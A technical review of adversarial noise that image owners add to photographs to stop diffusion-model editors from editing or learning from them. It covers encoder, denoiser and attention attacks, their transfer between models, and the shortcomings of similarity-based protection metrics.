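# Adversarial perturbations against diffusion models: transfer between models and the limits of noise-based image protection

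## What diffusion models do and what protective noise is

A protective perturbation is a pattern of computed noise that an image's owner adds before publishing the image, so that a generative AI model will fail to edit it or learn from it. The noise should be too faint for a person to notice. Owners are typically people who post portraits of themselves or artists who do not want their style copied. The adversary is anyone who later edits the image, or trains a model on it, without the owner's consent.

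Protective noise is a recent idea. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, and the early systems it covers that are most relevant here all date from 2023. PhotoGuard, by Hadi Salman and colleagues, defended against photo editing, AdvDM disrupted imitation by diffusion models, and Glaze cloaked artists' styles. Such systems compute the noise on a model that the owner can run, called the surrogate. The adversary then uses another model, the target, which the owner may never have seen. Noise that still works on the target is said to transfer. Whether it transfers depends a good deal on how a diffusion model processes an image.

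### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove Gaussian noise from them. This noise is drawn at random for every pixel from a bell curve. The protective noise that an owner adds to a picture is different because an algorithm computes it for that particular picture.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and define a thousand steps, each of which shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. A fixed number β_t sets the amount at step t, rising from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. There is no need to run the steps one after another, because they collapse into a single formula:

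$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;n$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $n$ is Gaussian noise of the same dimensions, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ over all steps up to $t$. (Most papers write ε for $n$, but we use ε for the owner's budget, defined below.) With these values, the image has a weight of 0.95 at step 100 and the Gaussian noise has a weight of 0.32. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and by step 1,000 the image's weight is 0.006.

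Going the other way is the part that takes learning. Ho and colleagues take a training image, pick a step at random, mix in Gaussian noise by the formula, and train a neural network to estimate that noise from the mixture alone. The loss is the squared difference between $n$ and the estimate $n_\theta(x_t, t)$. To make a new image they start from pure Gaussian noise and work backwards:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,n_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t\, n'$$

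Each step subtracts a small part of the estimated noise and scales the result back up. Every step except the last then adds fresh Gaussian noise $n'$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. In a text-to-image model, the network also takes the prompt as input, which steers its estimates towards an image that matches the text.

Many newer models use flow matching, in which the mixture is a linear interpolation between the image and Gaussian noise, $(1-t)\,x + t\,n$, with t running from 0 to 1 (some papers count t the other way). The network learns the direction from one end to the other instead of the noise. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both this scheme and the older one. The two are closely related, but an image owner whose protection method works by raising the model's training error has to redefine that error for flow matching.

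### Latent and pixel-space models

All of this takes a lot of computation on full-size images. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reported that training the strongest diffusion models at the time took 150 to 1,000 days on a V100 graphics processor. To reduce the computation, they compressed the images first. Their latent diffusion model has three parts: an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the image $x$ into a smaller code, or latent, $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. Noise is added to $z$, and the denoiser removes it. The decoder then turns the finished code back into pixels in a single pass.

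The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder, which developers train separately and can reuse with many different denoisers. Rombach and colleagues count this among the design's advantages. It also matters to the picture's owner, because two models that look unrelated may use the same encoder to process the picture.

Models may also use different autoencoders. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX image models, compared its own autoencoders with that of Stable Diffusion, the open latent model that much protective work targets. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, which Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces to 16,384 numbers. The FLUX.1 code is four times as large and the FLUX.2 code eight times, because editing needs a more faithful copy of the input. For *FLUX.2* (2025), Black Forest Labs also retrained the latent space from scratch, so an image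 protected with noise that exploits an older encoder passes through a new one.

A pixel-space diffusion model has no encoder. Its denoiser works directly on the pixels, as in Ho and colleagues' original model, so the owner's noise reaches it without being compressed. The first diffusion models were of this kind, and although the approach seemed for some years to have no future in large systems, it is coming back. *PixelDiT* (2025) describes a text-to-image model trained at about a megapixel without an autoencoder, and demonstrates image editing with it.

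Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, still call latent models the standard at scale, and their experiments help explain why. Trained from scratch on more than 20 billion image-text pairs, a pixel-space model lagged behind its latent counterpart for the same computing budget. But they could avoid this problem by training a model in latent space first and then converting it to pixel space. The converted versions of two current models, Z-Image and FLUX.2 klein, roughly matched the originals in quality and ran three to nearly five times as fast. An owner who publishes a picture today therefore can't assume that it will pass through an encoder before it reaches the denoiser.

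### What an adversary does with the picture

One way to edit an image with a diffusion model, described in *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), is to add Gaussian noise to it, stop well short of pure noise, and run the denoiser from there. More Gaussian noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input. For rough paintings, starting between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way to pure noise worked well. Latent models add the Gaussian noise to the image's latent code instead. In both cases, the input already carries the owner's protective noise when the Gaussian noise is added.

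Recent editors use the picture as a reference instead. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, encode it with a frozen autoencoder, turn the code into a sequence of tokens (the units a transformer network processes), and append these to the tokens of the image under construction. Only the new image starts as Gaussian noise. The denoiser has the reference before it at every step and takes from it whatever the instruction leaves unchanged. FLUX.2 follows the same plan with up to ten references: *GenPA* (2026), which adapts the small version, FLUX.2 klein, to robot control, lists the model's inputs as text, clean reference latents and noised target latents. (A successor, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3*, entered early access in July 2026, beginning with video.)

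Here, Gaussian noise never covers the protected picture, which should help the perturbation survive. But a perturbation that the owner computed against the spoil-and-repair procedure was designed for a different sequence of steps in the model.

The adversary can also alter the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a few pictures of one person, or by one artist, until the model can produce that face or style on request. LoRA, a common lighter form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *HazeFlux* (2026), a system for removing haze from photographs, takes this approach with FLUX.2 klein. Its first stage of training updates only the adapters and leaves the transformer and autoencoder fixed. During fine-tuning, the protected pictures still pass through the encoder, but the noise has to spoil what the model learns, and the damage must show in images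 that the adversary later generates from quite different prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate protection against training from protection against a finished model. An owner may need both, since reference editors can already place a known face in new scenes without fine-tuning, as Batifol and colleagues point out.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

Protective noise relies on an effect discovered earlier in image classifiers. For almost any input x, there is a perturbation δ so faint that x + δ looks identical to x, yet the model's output changes: $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. The perturbed input is called an adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to faint statistical patterns in images that trained networks rely on and human vision ignores, and they note that networks remain vulnerable after a decade of new architectures.

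δ is usually kept faint with a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, each red, green or blue value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) tests budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The budget is convenient but measures visibility only loosely, because a change of 8 is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel.

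Finding a good δ within the budget is a job for projected gradient descent. The owner chooses a loss L, a number that is large when the surrogate does badly, and repeats one update:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left[\,x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla L(x^{k})\right)\right]$$

The gradient ∇L describes how a small change to each pixel value would affect the loss. The sign keeps only the direction that raises the loss, η is the step size, and the projection Π returns any value that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may then range from 112 to 128. If the gradient is positive at each of the first four steps, the value rises to 128. A fifth positive gradient would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the next value is 126. Because the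 size of the gradient is ignored, a pixel value with little influence on the loss changes by the same amount at each step as one with a large influence. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each step updates all 786,432 values.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which is why the owner needs a surrogate. PhotoGuard offered two options for L, which *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) summarises. Disturbing the encoder's output is simple but protects less, while disturbing the whole denoising process protects better but requires a lot of computation.

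### The owner's problem

Zhang and colleagues give the task a general form. The owner applies a transformation T to the image x and releases $\tilde{x} = T(x)$, subject to two conditions:

$$d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad F(g(\tilde{x})) \neq y$$

In the first, d is some distance between images, and the condition keeps the picture useful to human viewers. If d is the largest pixel change, this condition is the budget just described. In the second, F is the adversary's model, y is the output the adversary wants from it, and g is whatever happens to the file before it reaches the model, such as compression and resizing by a platform or deliberate cleaning by the adversary. The owner knows only that F and g each come from some broad family of possibilities, and has to choose T before either is fixed. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIN* that the editing instruction is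 also unknown when the image is released, so noise computed against one instruction must work against others.

Projected gradient descent on a surrogate solves a much smaller problem, because it raises the loss of only one known model and, in the plain version above, omits g. The protection then depends on how well that solution carries over to the full problem.

"Fails" also needs a meaning. A classifier's output is a label, and it changes or it does not, but an edited photograph can be a little worse, or wrong in one corner. Researchers mostly fall back on general measures of image similarity:

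- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the responses they produce inside a trained neural network, and a low value means that they look alike.
- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared difference between the pixels of two images in decibels, with higher values for closer images.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two whole sets of images by the statistics of their network features, and falls as the sets grow more alike.

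An owner wants the same similarity measures to give a high score when comparing the protected picture with the original, and a low score when comparing an edit of the protected picture with the same edit of the original. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) criticises using the measures to compare edits because this ignores whether the edit followed the instruction.

PSNR also indicates how small the noise is. If every pixel value moves by the full 8/255, the PSNR is about 30 decibels. Black Forest Labs measured 25.1 decibels for pictures that had only passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, and 31.5 for FLUX.2's. By this measure, the older autoencoder alone changes a picture more than the owner's protective noise is allowed to.

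### Who knows what about the model

In image protection, the owner perturbs the image to make the model fail, so the "attack" is the protection. This reverses the roles in research on attacks, where the person who perturbs the image is the adversary and the model is what needs defending. The same terms describe the owner's access to the target model. In the white-box case the owner has the model itself, in the gray-box case some part of it, often a publicly available encoder, and in the black-box case only unrelated surrogates. Someone who wants to show that a classifier is safe tests it against a white-box attacker, because that is the worst case. For an image owner, white-box access is the easiest case. The black-box case is the hardest and also the usual one, since owners can rarely inspect the service that will process their pictures.

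Most published protections have evidence only from the easier white-box and gray-box settings. Zhang and colleagues list twenty protections against still-image editors and inpainting models, which fill in a masked part of a picture. They grade five, including PhotoGuard, as having only white-box evidence, eleven as having gray-box evidence and four as having black-box evidence. Their survey treats transfer as a general property of adversarial examples, which lets an image's owner protect it without access to the target model. *MIRAGE* (2026), by contrast, states that perturbations against diffusion models, unlike those against classifiers, do not transfer from one model to another, and that even noise designed to transfer was ineffective against commercial editing systems. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because the four black-box methods were reported to transfer to particular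 research models, and a commercial editor is a harder test.

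## How the noise is computed on a surrogate model

Even an owner who has the adversary's exact model must choose the loss L that projected gradient descent will raise. That choice determines which part of the model the noise disturbs, how much computation the noise requires, and how much the owner must know about the edit in advance. *DCT-Shield* (2025) sorts earlier protections by whether they attack the encoder, the denoiser or both. More recent protections, for transformer-based editors, attack the attention layers inside the denoiser. If the surrogate and the target are the same model and nobody alters the protected file before it is edited, the measured protection is about the best an owner can hope for.

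### Attacks on the encoder

The cheapest option is to attack the encoder, since a latent diffusion model sees the picture only through the code that the encoder produces. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), who introduced PhotoGuard in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, pull this code towards a target:

$$L = -\left\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2$$

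The target can be the code of a plain grey image. After 200 steps with a budget of 16/255, a person still sees the photograph, but the denoiser receives a code much closer to that of the grey image. The prompt, the seed and the denoiser don't appear in the formula, so the owner needs only the encoder and doesn't have to predict the edit. The computation is also fast. In *Copying as Defense*, which compares several protections, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) measured 0.039 seconds per step on FLUX.1 Kontext, or about half a minute for 800 steps. Glaze works in a similar way but takes its target from a picture in another style.

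The drawback of the encoder attack is that the editor still follows the prompt. Salman and colleagues give the example of an adversary who uses the prompt "two men in a wedding" to edit a protected photograph of two men watching tennis. The result contained visible artefacts but still showed two men in wedding suits.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *EditShield*, push the code away from its original value instead of towards a chosen one:

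$$L = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left\|\mathcal{E}(f(x+\delta)) - \mathcal{E}(x)\right\|_2^2 - \beta\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The function f is a small random change to the picture, such as a blur, a slight rotation or a crop. Averaging over f makes the noise less dependent on exact pixel positions. The β term penalises visible noise. Without f, the distance between the two codes would start at zero, with no gradient to follow, which is presumably why Chen and colleagues begin from a slightly noisy copy of the picture.

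They used a budget of 4/255 and only 30 steps. They tested the result on 3,000 pictures with InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction-following editor built on Stable Diffusion, and a fine-tuned version of it. On the fine-tuned version, the PSNR of the edited images was 19.1 decibels without protection, 17.6 with PhotoGuard and 16.8 with EditShield. These differences are modest, and PSNR doesn't measure whether an edit succeeded, so Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to grade 100 edits, and 50 people to grade 20. The people judged that most edits of protected pictures did not meet the request.

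### Attacks on the denoiser

AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, starts from a different idea: the noise should make the picture look improbable to the model. A diffusion model can't compute the probability of a picture directly, but its training loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability. AdvDM therefore raises the training loss:

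$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\left\|n - n_\theta(z_t, t)\right\|_2^2, \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;n$$

AdvDM adjusts the picture to raise this number, which training lowers by adjusting the weights. This doesn't guarantee success, because the number is an upper bound and can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same. The adversarial noise now depends on the denoiser as well as the encoder. To avoid fitting it to one diffusion step or one draw of Gaussian noise, AdvDM picks both at random for every update.

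More updates cover more of these combinations, but with diminishing returns. Liang and colleagues had a model learn to depict aeroplanes from protected photographs and compared its output with the photographs using FID, which is higher when the two sets of images are less alike. The FID rose from 123 with 10 updates to 186 with 40 and 212 with 1,000, while the time per picture rose from 1.8 seconds to 6.3 and then 167. They chose 40 updates and a budget of 8/255. They show examples of direct edits to protected pictures but give no measurements for them.

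Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, add an encoder term to AdvDM's loss:

$$L = w\,\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\left\|n - n_\theta(z_t, t)\right\|_2^2 - \left\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(y)\right\|_2$$

The target y is another picture, and the weight w (10,000 by default) balances the two terms. Liang and Wu used 100 steps and a large budget of 17/255. In a fine-tuning test with four targets, a black image gave the weakest protection and high-contrast images gave the strongest. PhotoGuard's plain grey target may therefore not be the best choice either, although four targets are too few to settle it. Changing w had no consistent effect. Liang and Wu suspect that the two terms partly work against each other.

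Both methods are expensive because they need the gradient of the denoiser. By the chain rule, and leaving out a constant, the gradient of AdvDM's loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\left[\left(n_\theta(z_t,t) - n\right)\frac{\partial n_\theta}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right]$$

The middle factor requires backpropagation through the whole denoising network. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, simply leave it out:

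$$\nabla_x L \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\left[\lambda(t)\left(n_\theta(z_t,t) - n\right)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right]$$

The weight λ(t) depends only on the step. The denoiser still runs once to produce its estimate, but the gradient passes only through the encoder. This shortcut, called score distillation, comes from work on generating 3D objects from text. Xue and colleagues report that it halves time and memory use without weakening the protection. They attribute this to the encoder being much easier to disturb than the denoiser.

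They also found that *lowering* the training loss protects a picture. The edits come out blurred instead of chaotic, and the noise follows the edges in the picture and looks more natural. AdvDM is based on the idea that noise protects a picture by making it less probable to the model. That can't be the whole explanation if noise that makes the picture more probable also protects it.

### An attack on the whole process

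PhotoGuard's second version treats the editor as a single function f, from the input picture to the finished edit:

$$L = -\left\|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2$$

The function includes the encoder, every denoising step, the decoder, the prompt and, for inpainting, the mask. The noise now disrupts the model's use of the prompt as well as the picture. In the tennis example, the wedding suits disappeared.

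Salman and colleagues tested the encoder attack and the whole-process attack on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing each edit of a protected picture with the same edit of the original. Lower similarity means stronger protection. The PSNR was 19.2 decibels with random noise of the same strength, 14.9 with the encoder attack and 13.6 with the whole-process attack. The FID, which is higher when the edits are less similar, was 83, 131 and 168. The attacks therefore changed the edits a lot, but Salman and colleagues judged whether the edits had become unrealistic by looking at examples.

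The extra strength takes a lot of computation and memory, because denoising runs the same large network many times and backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of every run. A graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could not hold them, so Salman and colleagues backpropagated through only a few steps. According to *MIRAGE*, later work concentrated on the encoder because of these demands. Editing models have since grown much larger (FLUX.2 has 32 billion parameters), and in *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) call the whole-process attack impractical for them.

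### Attacks on attention

Editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 process the tokens of the owner's picture, the reference, together with those of the instruction and of the image under construction, the canvas. In each attention layer, a token gathers information from all the others, using weights that add up to one. If $A_{qk}$ is the weight that canvas token q gives to token k, and R is the set of reference tokens, then

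$$m_q = \sum_{k\in R} A_{qk}$$

is the share of its attention that q gives to the owner's picture.

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried the equivalent of AdvDM on FLUX.1 Kontext, raising the error in its flow-matching training loss. This produced some blur and odd lighting, but the faces stayed recognisable. They then removed the attention from canvas to reference by hand while the model was running, and it generated an image from the text alone. DeContext looks for noise with the same effect:

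$$L = 1 - \operatorname{mean}(m_q)$$

The average runs over canvas tokens, attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation) and selected transformer blocks. FLUX.1 Kontext has 19 "double-stream" blocks, which use separate weights for text and image tokens, followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks, which use the same weights for both. DeContext acts on roughly the first two thirds of the single-stream blocks, and only at the noisiest diffusion steps, where the reference has the most influence. At these steps the canvas is almost pure Gaussian noise, so the owner can use random noise in its place and doesn't need to generate an edit.

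The attention weights still depend on the instruction, the step and the canvas noise. Shen and colleagues warn that a perturbation fitted to one combination of these will fail on any other, so DeContext samples a new combination for each of its 800 updates, taking the instruction from a list of 60.

DeContext aims to produce a realistic picture of somebody else. To test this, Shen and colleagues used portraits of 50 people from a public face dataset and generated 30 images from each. With the prompt "a photo of this person", which was not on the list of 60 prompts, a face-recognition network's similarity score between input and output fell from 0.79 to 0.12. The drop was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.36, when the prompt had the person looking at a mirror.

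VETO also acts on attention, but it tries to make the attention unselective. Its loss is an entropy, summed over both directions between the canvas c and the reference r:

$$L = H(A^{c\to r}) + H(A^{r\to c}), \qquad H(A^{a\to b}) = -\sum_{q\in a}\sum_{k\in b} A_{qk}\log A_{qk}$$

Suppose a canvas token gives 0.4 of its attention to a single patch of the reference. This contributes 0.37 to the entropy. Spreading the same 0.4 evenly over 100 patches raises the contribution to 2.2, and doubling the total to 0.8 as well raises it to 3.9. VETO therefore favors noise that makes canvas tokens give more attention to the reference and spread it evenly across the patches. The editor still uses the reference, but is less able to retrieve the details it needs.

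VETO uses an empty instruction, so the owner doesn't have to supply a list of guessed instructions. For the canvas, it mixes the protected picture's code with Gaussian noise, $(1-t)\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) + t\,n$, which looks more like a half-finished edit than pure noise does. The gradient can then reach the pixels through either the canvas or the reference, and VETO uses only the canvas route. On FLUX.2, sending the gradient through the reference instead raised the edit success rate from 3.3% to 22%. A hundred updates took 70 seconds per picture and 34 gibibytes of memory on an A100 data-centre processor. DeContext needed nearly three minutes and 66 gibibytes for the same number of updates.

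Grebe and colleagues tested VETO on their own benchmark of 300 synthetic pictures, each with an editing instruction. Half of the instructions change something in the existing scene, and the other half place the subject in a new one. Two thirds are defamatory or violent. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, judged the results, and counted an edit as successful only if it carried out the instruction, kept the subject recognisable and had no artefacts that made it unconvincing. On FLUX.2, VETO reduced the edit success rate from 81.00% to 3.33% with a budget of 4/255. Human raters gave similar figures, 89% and 4%.

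DeContext did much worse in this comparison, with 31.3% at 32/255, but Grebe and colleagues had given it 100 updates instead of its usual 800. When they repeated the test with 800 updates on 30 of the pictures, DeContext's rate at 32/255 fell from 40% to 6.7%. VETO reached the same 6.7% at 4/255, and its noise was far less visible, with an LPIPS of 0.04 against DeContext's 0.51. So the main test exaggerates DeContext's weakness, but VETO still needs much less noise.

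VETO was less effective on FIBO-Edit, a smaller editor that first expands the instruction into a structured description of the picture and the planned change. Even at 12/255, 10% of edits succeeded, compared with 58% without protection.

### Making the editor return its input

Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that DeContext pushes attention in the wrong direction. Because the weights add up to one, reducing the canvas's attention to the reference increases its attention to the instruction and to itself, and an editor can carry out many instructions with just those. Averaging over the reference tokens is also a problem. In one of their full-body photographs, the face covers only 49 of the 1,024 tokens, so the noise can lower the average mostly by acting on the background.

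To test the argument, they overrode the attention weights of FLUX.1 Kontext. When canvas tokens could not attend to the reference, the model produced plausible edits. When they could attend only to the reference in the first several blocks, the model reproduced its input. It returned a black image when the reference was black. They also scored how well the output matched the requested edit on ten photographs. As the intervention covered more blocks, the score hardly changed in the first condition and fell steadily in the second.

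Copying as Defense looks for noise that produces the second condition:

$$L = -\operatorname{mean}\left[(1-m_q)^2\right]$$

The square gives the most weight to the tokens that attend to the reference least, which makes it harder for a large background to hide a small face. On FLUX.1 Kontext the loss covers only the first ten double-stream blocks, so the computation can stop after the tenth. Each step takes about half as long as a DeContext step, and all 1,000 steps take just under 11 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for DeContext's 800. The instruction is again empty.

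The main test used 30 synthetic full-body photographs from a benchmark called BodyBench, with 15 edits of each and a noise budget of 12/255. An open model, Qwen3-VL, judged the 450 results, with no human raters. The edit success rate was 5.1% with Copying as Defense and 24.9% with DeContext. It was 44.2% when the noise was computed to raise the training error, so the approach that Shen and colleagues had dismissed does offer some protection. On 20 real portraits, where the face fills most of the frame, the rates were much closer, at 16% for Copying as Defense and 21% for DeContext, which fits the argument about small faces.

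The method's name somewhat overstates how faithfully the editor returns its input. A faithful copy would closely preserve the face, but on the full-body photographs, face similarity fell from 0.78 for ordinary edits to 0.27, slightly lower than the 0.28 under DeContext. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the outputs as "lossy" copies, and some contain visible artefacts. The method also did poorly on FIBO-Edit with full-body photographs, where 56% of edits still succeeded, compared with 48% for simply raising the training error.

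It is also unclear how much the direction of the change in attention matters. In a controlled comparison on FLUX.1 Kontext, the edit success rate was 80.7% when attention to the reference was lowered and 5.1% when it was raised in the same blocks. But these were double-stream blocks, where Shen and colleagues had already found suppression weak. DeContext acts on the single-stream blocks for that reason. And when Grebe and colleagues replaced VETO's entropy with plain suppression on FLUX.2, the edit success rate rose only from 3.3% to 8.3%. Part of the protection may come from disturbing the early blocks, regardless of direction.

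The two benchmarks rank the methods quite differently. The table lists edit success rates with matched models. The budgets in the first column of results are those Grebe and colleagues chose for each method as its best compromise between protection and visible noise.

| Protection | FLUX.2, 300 edits (Grebe and colleagues) | FLUX.1 Kontext, 450 edits at 12/255 (Abdel Magid and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
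| None | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 12.0% at 12/255 | 81.8% |
| EditShield | 5.7% at 8/255 | not tested |
| DeContext | 31.3% at 32/255 | 24.9% |
| VETO | 3.3% at 4/255 | not tested |
| Copying as Defense | not tested | 5.1% |

PhotoGuard's encoder attack stopped most edits in one test and none in the other, though both tests used the same budget and gave it access to the right encoder. The tests used different editors, pictures, instructions and judges, and each team wrote its own adaptation of PhotoGuard, so it's hard to say what caused the difference. But a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence about the next, even when the noise is computed on a matched model.

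### What the owner still has to guess

Even with the right model, the owner doesn't know what instruction the adversary will give it. Encoder attacks avoid this problem because they don't use an instruction. DeContext samples instructions from its list, while VETO and Copying as Defense optimise with an empty instruction and rely on the effect carrying over to real ones. FIBO-Edit needs a description of the picture even when the instruction is empty.

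The kind of edit also affects how much noise the owner needs. With a noise budget of 8/255 on FIBO-Edit, DeContext let through 10% of edits that changed the existing scene, but 32% of those that moved the subject to a new one. An owner who tested only changes to the existing scene would probably choose too small a budget.

With an inpainting model, the mask is also unknown when the noise is computed. In the tennis photograph, the mask kept the men's heads and let the model replace everything else. Another adversary might keep the whole bodies, or only one of the men. The function f in PhotoGuard's whole-process attack depends on the mask, so noise computed for one mask may not work for another. Editors that take only a picture and an instruction avoid this uncertainty because they don't need a mask.

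The owner also has to choose the state from which denoising starts. In the older procedure, the adversary adds Gaussian noise to the picture itself, and the owner doesn't know how much. AdvDM samples from all noise levels, so part of its computation goes to levels the adversary may never use. Reference editors always start the canvas from pure noise, but what it looks like a few steps later depends on the instruction. The owner has to use a substitute for that later canvas, and the best one seems to vary by model. When Grebe and colleagues sent the gradient through the reference, pure noise gave better protection on FLUX.2, while the noised picture did slightly better on FIBO-Edit.

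Finally, the seed determines the random numbers in the Gaussian noise. Salman and colleagues searched for a seed that produced a convincing edit of the unprotected picture, then reused it on the protected one. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the protection, but a real adversary would search for a seed that works on the protected picture. To measure how much this helps, Grebe and colleagues ran each of their 300 edits on FLUX.2 with five different seeds, counting an edit as successful if any of the five attempts worked. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 7.3% against VETO and from 31.3% to 51.7% against DeContext.

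## How protection is measured, and when noise helps the editor

An edit success rate measures how often the adversary gets the picture they asked for. Many papers instead measure how much the edit of the protected picture differs from the edit of the original, but a large difference doesn't necessarily mean that the edit failed. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) states that a large deviation from the original edit signifies a successful defence. Two papers from October 2026 still score protection this way. Gu and colleagues use five similarity measures, and *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) uses LPIPS and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure.

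### A large distance with a successful edit

Suppose an adversary asks an editor to put the man in a portrait into a prison cell. The man fills a quarter of the frame. Editing the original gives a cell with pale walls, at a grey value of 200. Editing the protected picture gives dark walls, at a value of 80, and the man looks the same in both. The average squared difference is 0.75 × 120², or 10,800, so

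$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{10{,}800} \approx 7.8 \text{ decibels}$$

This is far below the 13.6 decibels of PhotoGuard's whole-process attack, so the protection is excellent by this measure, even though the man is in a prison cell both times.

PSNR can also understate protection. Suppose the instruction is to put a small knife in the man's hand, and the noise makes the editor leave the knife out but changes nothing else. If the knife would have covered 1% of the picture and those pixels differ by 100, the PSNR is 28 decibels. That is high enough to make the protection look nearly useless, even though it completely defeated the edit.

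*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* gives a real example with the instruction "make her a witch". The edit of the original photograph had heavy witch make-up, while the edits of two protected versions had features such as a pointed hat instead. These two edits had PSNRs of 14.5 and 21.3 decibels against the edit of the original, but both plainly showed a witch. In PhotoGuard's tests, random noise gave a PSNR of 19.2 decibels, though Salman and colleagues described the resulting edits as almost identical to those of the unprotected pictures.

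Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), in *BODYBENCH*, tested four protections against inpainting that undresses people, using 648 synthetic adults and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The distance measures PSNR and SSIM correlated only weakly with nudity in the output (−0.16 and −0.18). A similarity score from CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, correlated more strongly (−0.55). They argue that a defence succeeds only if the output is neither harmful to the person depicted nor useful to the attacker.

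### When protected pictures follow the prompt better

Protective noise might even help the editor. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) edited protected and unprotected images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five seeds, and measured how well each result matched the prompt.

They tested PhotoGuard on Flickr8k, which has over 8,000 captioned photographs. A language model rewrote each caption into two prompts, one close to the original and one far from it. For "a young girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin", the close prompt described a boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house, and the far one was "two cats lounging on a couch". They also converted over 1,000 photographs from Flickr1024 to seven art styles. For Mist and Glaze, they used paintings from WikiArt and asked for a random, unrelated style.

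Two automatic scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, measured how well the image matched the text. The table gives the share of cases in which the edit of the protected image scored at least as high as the edit of the original.

| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompts | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard, far prompts | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard, photographs to art styles | 77.5% | 68.4% |
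| Mist, paintings to another style | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze, paintings to another style | 54.1% | 56.9% |

If the noise made no difference, these figures would be about 50%, or slightly more because ties count. The Mist and Glaze results are therefore weak evidence that noise helps, though decent evidence that it doesn't weaken the prompt. The PhotoGuard results are stronger evidence that it helps, especially for art styles.

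Tang and colleagues attribute the effect to the way this editor adds noise to the picture's latent code and then removes it, guided by the prompt. They argue that protective noise leaves the code noisier at every step, which lets the prompt change the picture more. As a check, they replaced PhotoGuard's noise with random Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 5 on the 255-point scale. The average match with the prompt again rose in every setting, so the effect doesn't require a computed pattern.

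### Is it really the extra noise?

The control experiment supports the claim that noise in general can improve prompt matching. The rest of the explanation is less secure. With the weights given earlier for step 500, the mixture contains 0.28 of the image and 0.96 of Gaussian noise. Even if protection added a random disturbance half as strong as the code itself, the total noise would be

$$\sqrt{0.96^2 + (0.28 \times 0.5)^2} \approx 0.97$$

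which is only 1% more. At that point the editor's own noise swamps the owner's. To have much effect, the disturbance has to survive the early denoising steps, which means that the denoiser is treating it as part of the picture.

This would fit an earlier finding by Xue and colleagues. They ran protected pictures through the encoder and decoder alone, without denoising, and already saw the patterns that later appeared in the edits. For PhotoGuard and Mist, the result resembled the target image. So a simpler explanation may be that the code contains less of the original picture, which gives the prompt more influence over the edit.

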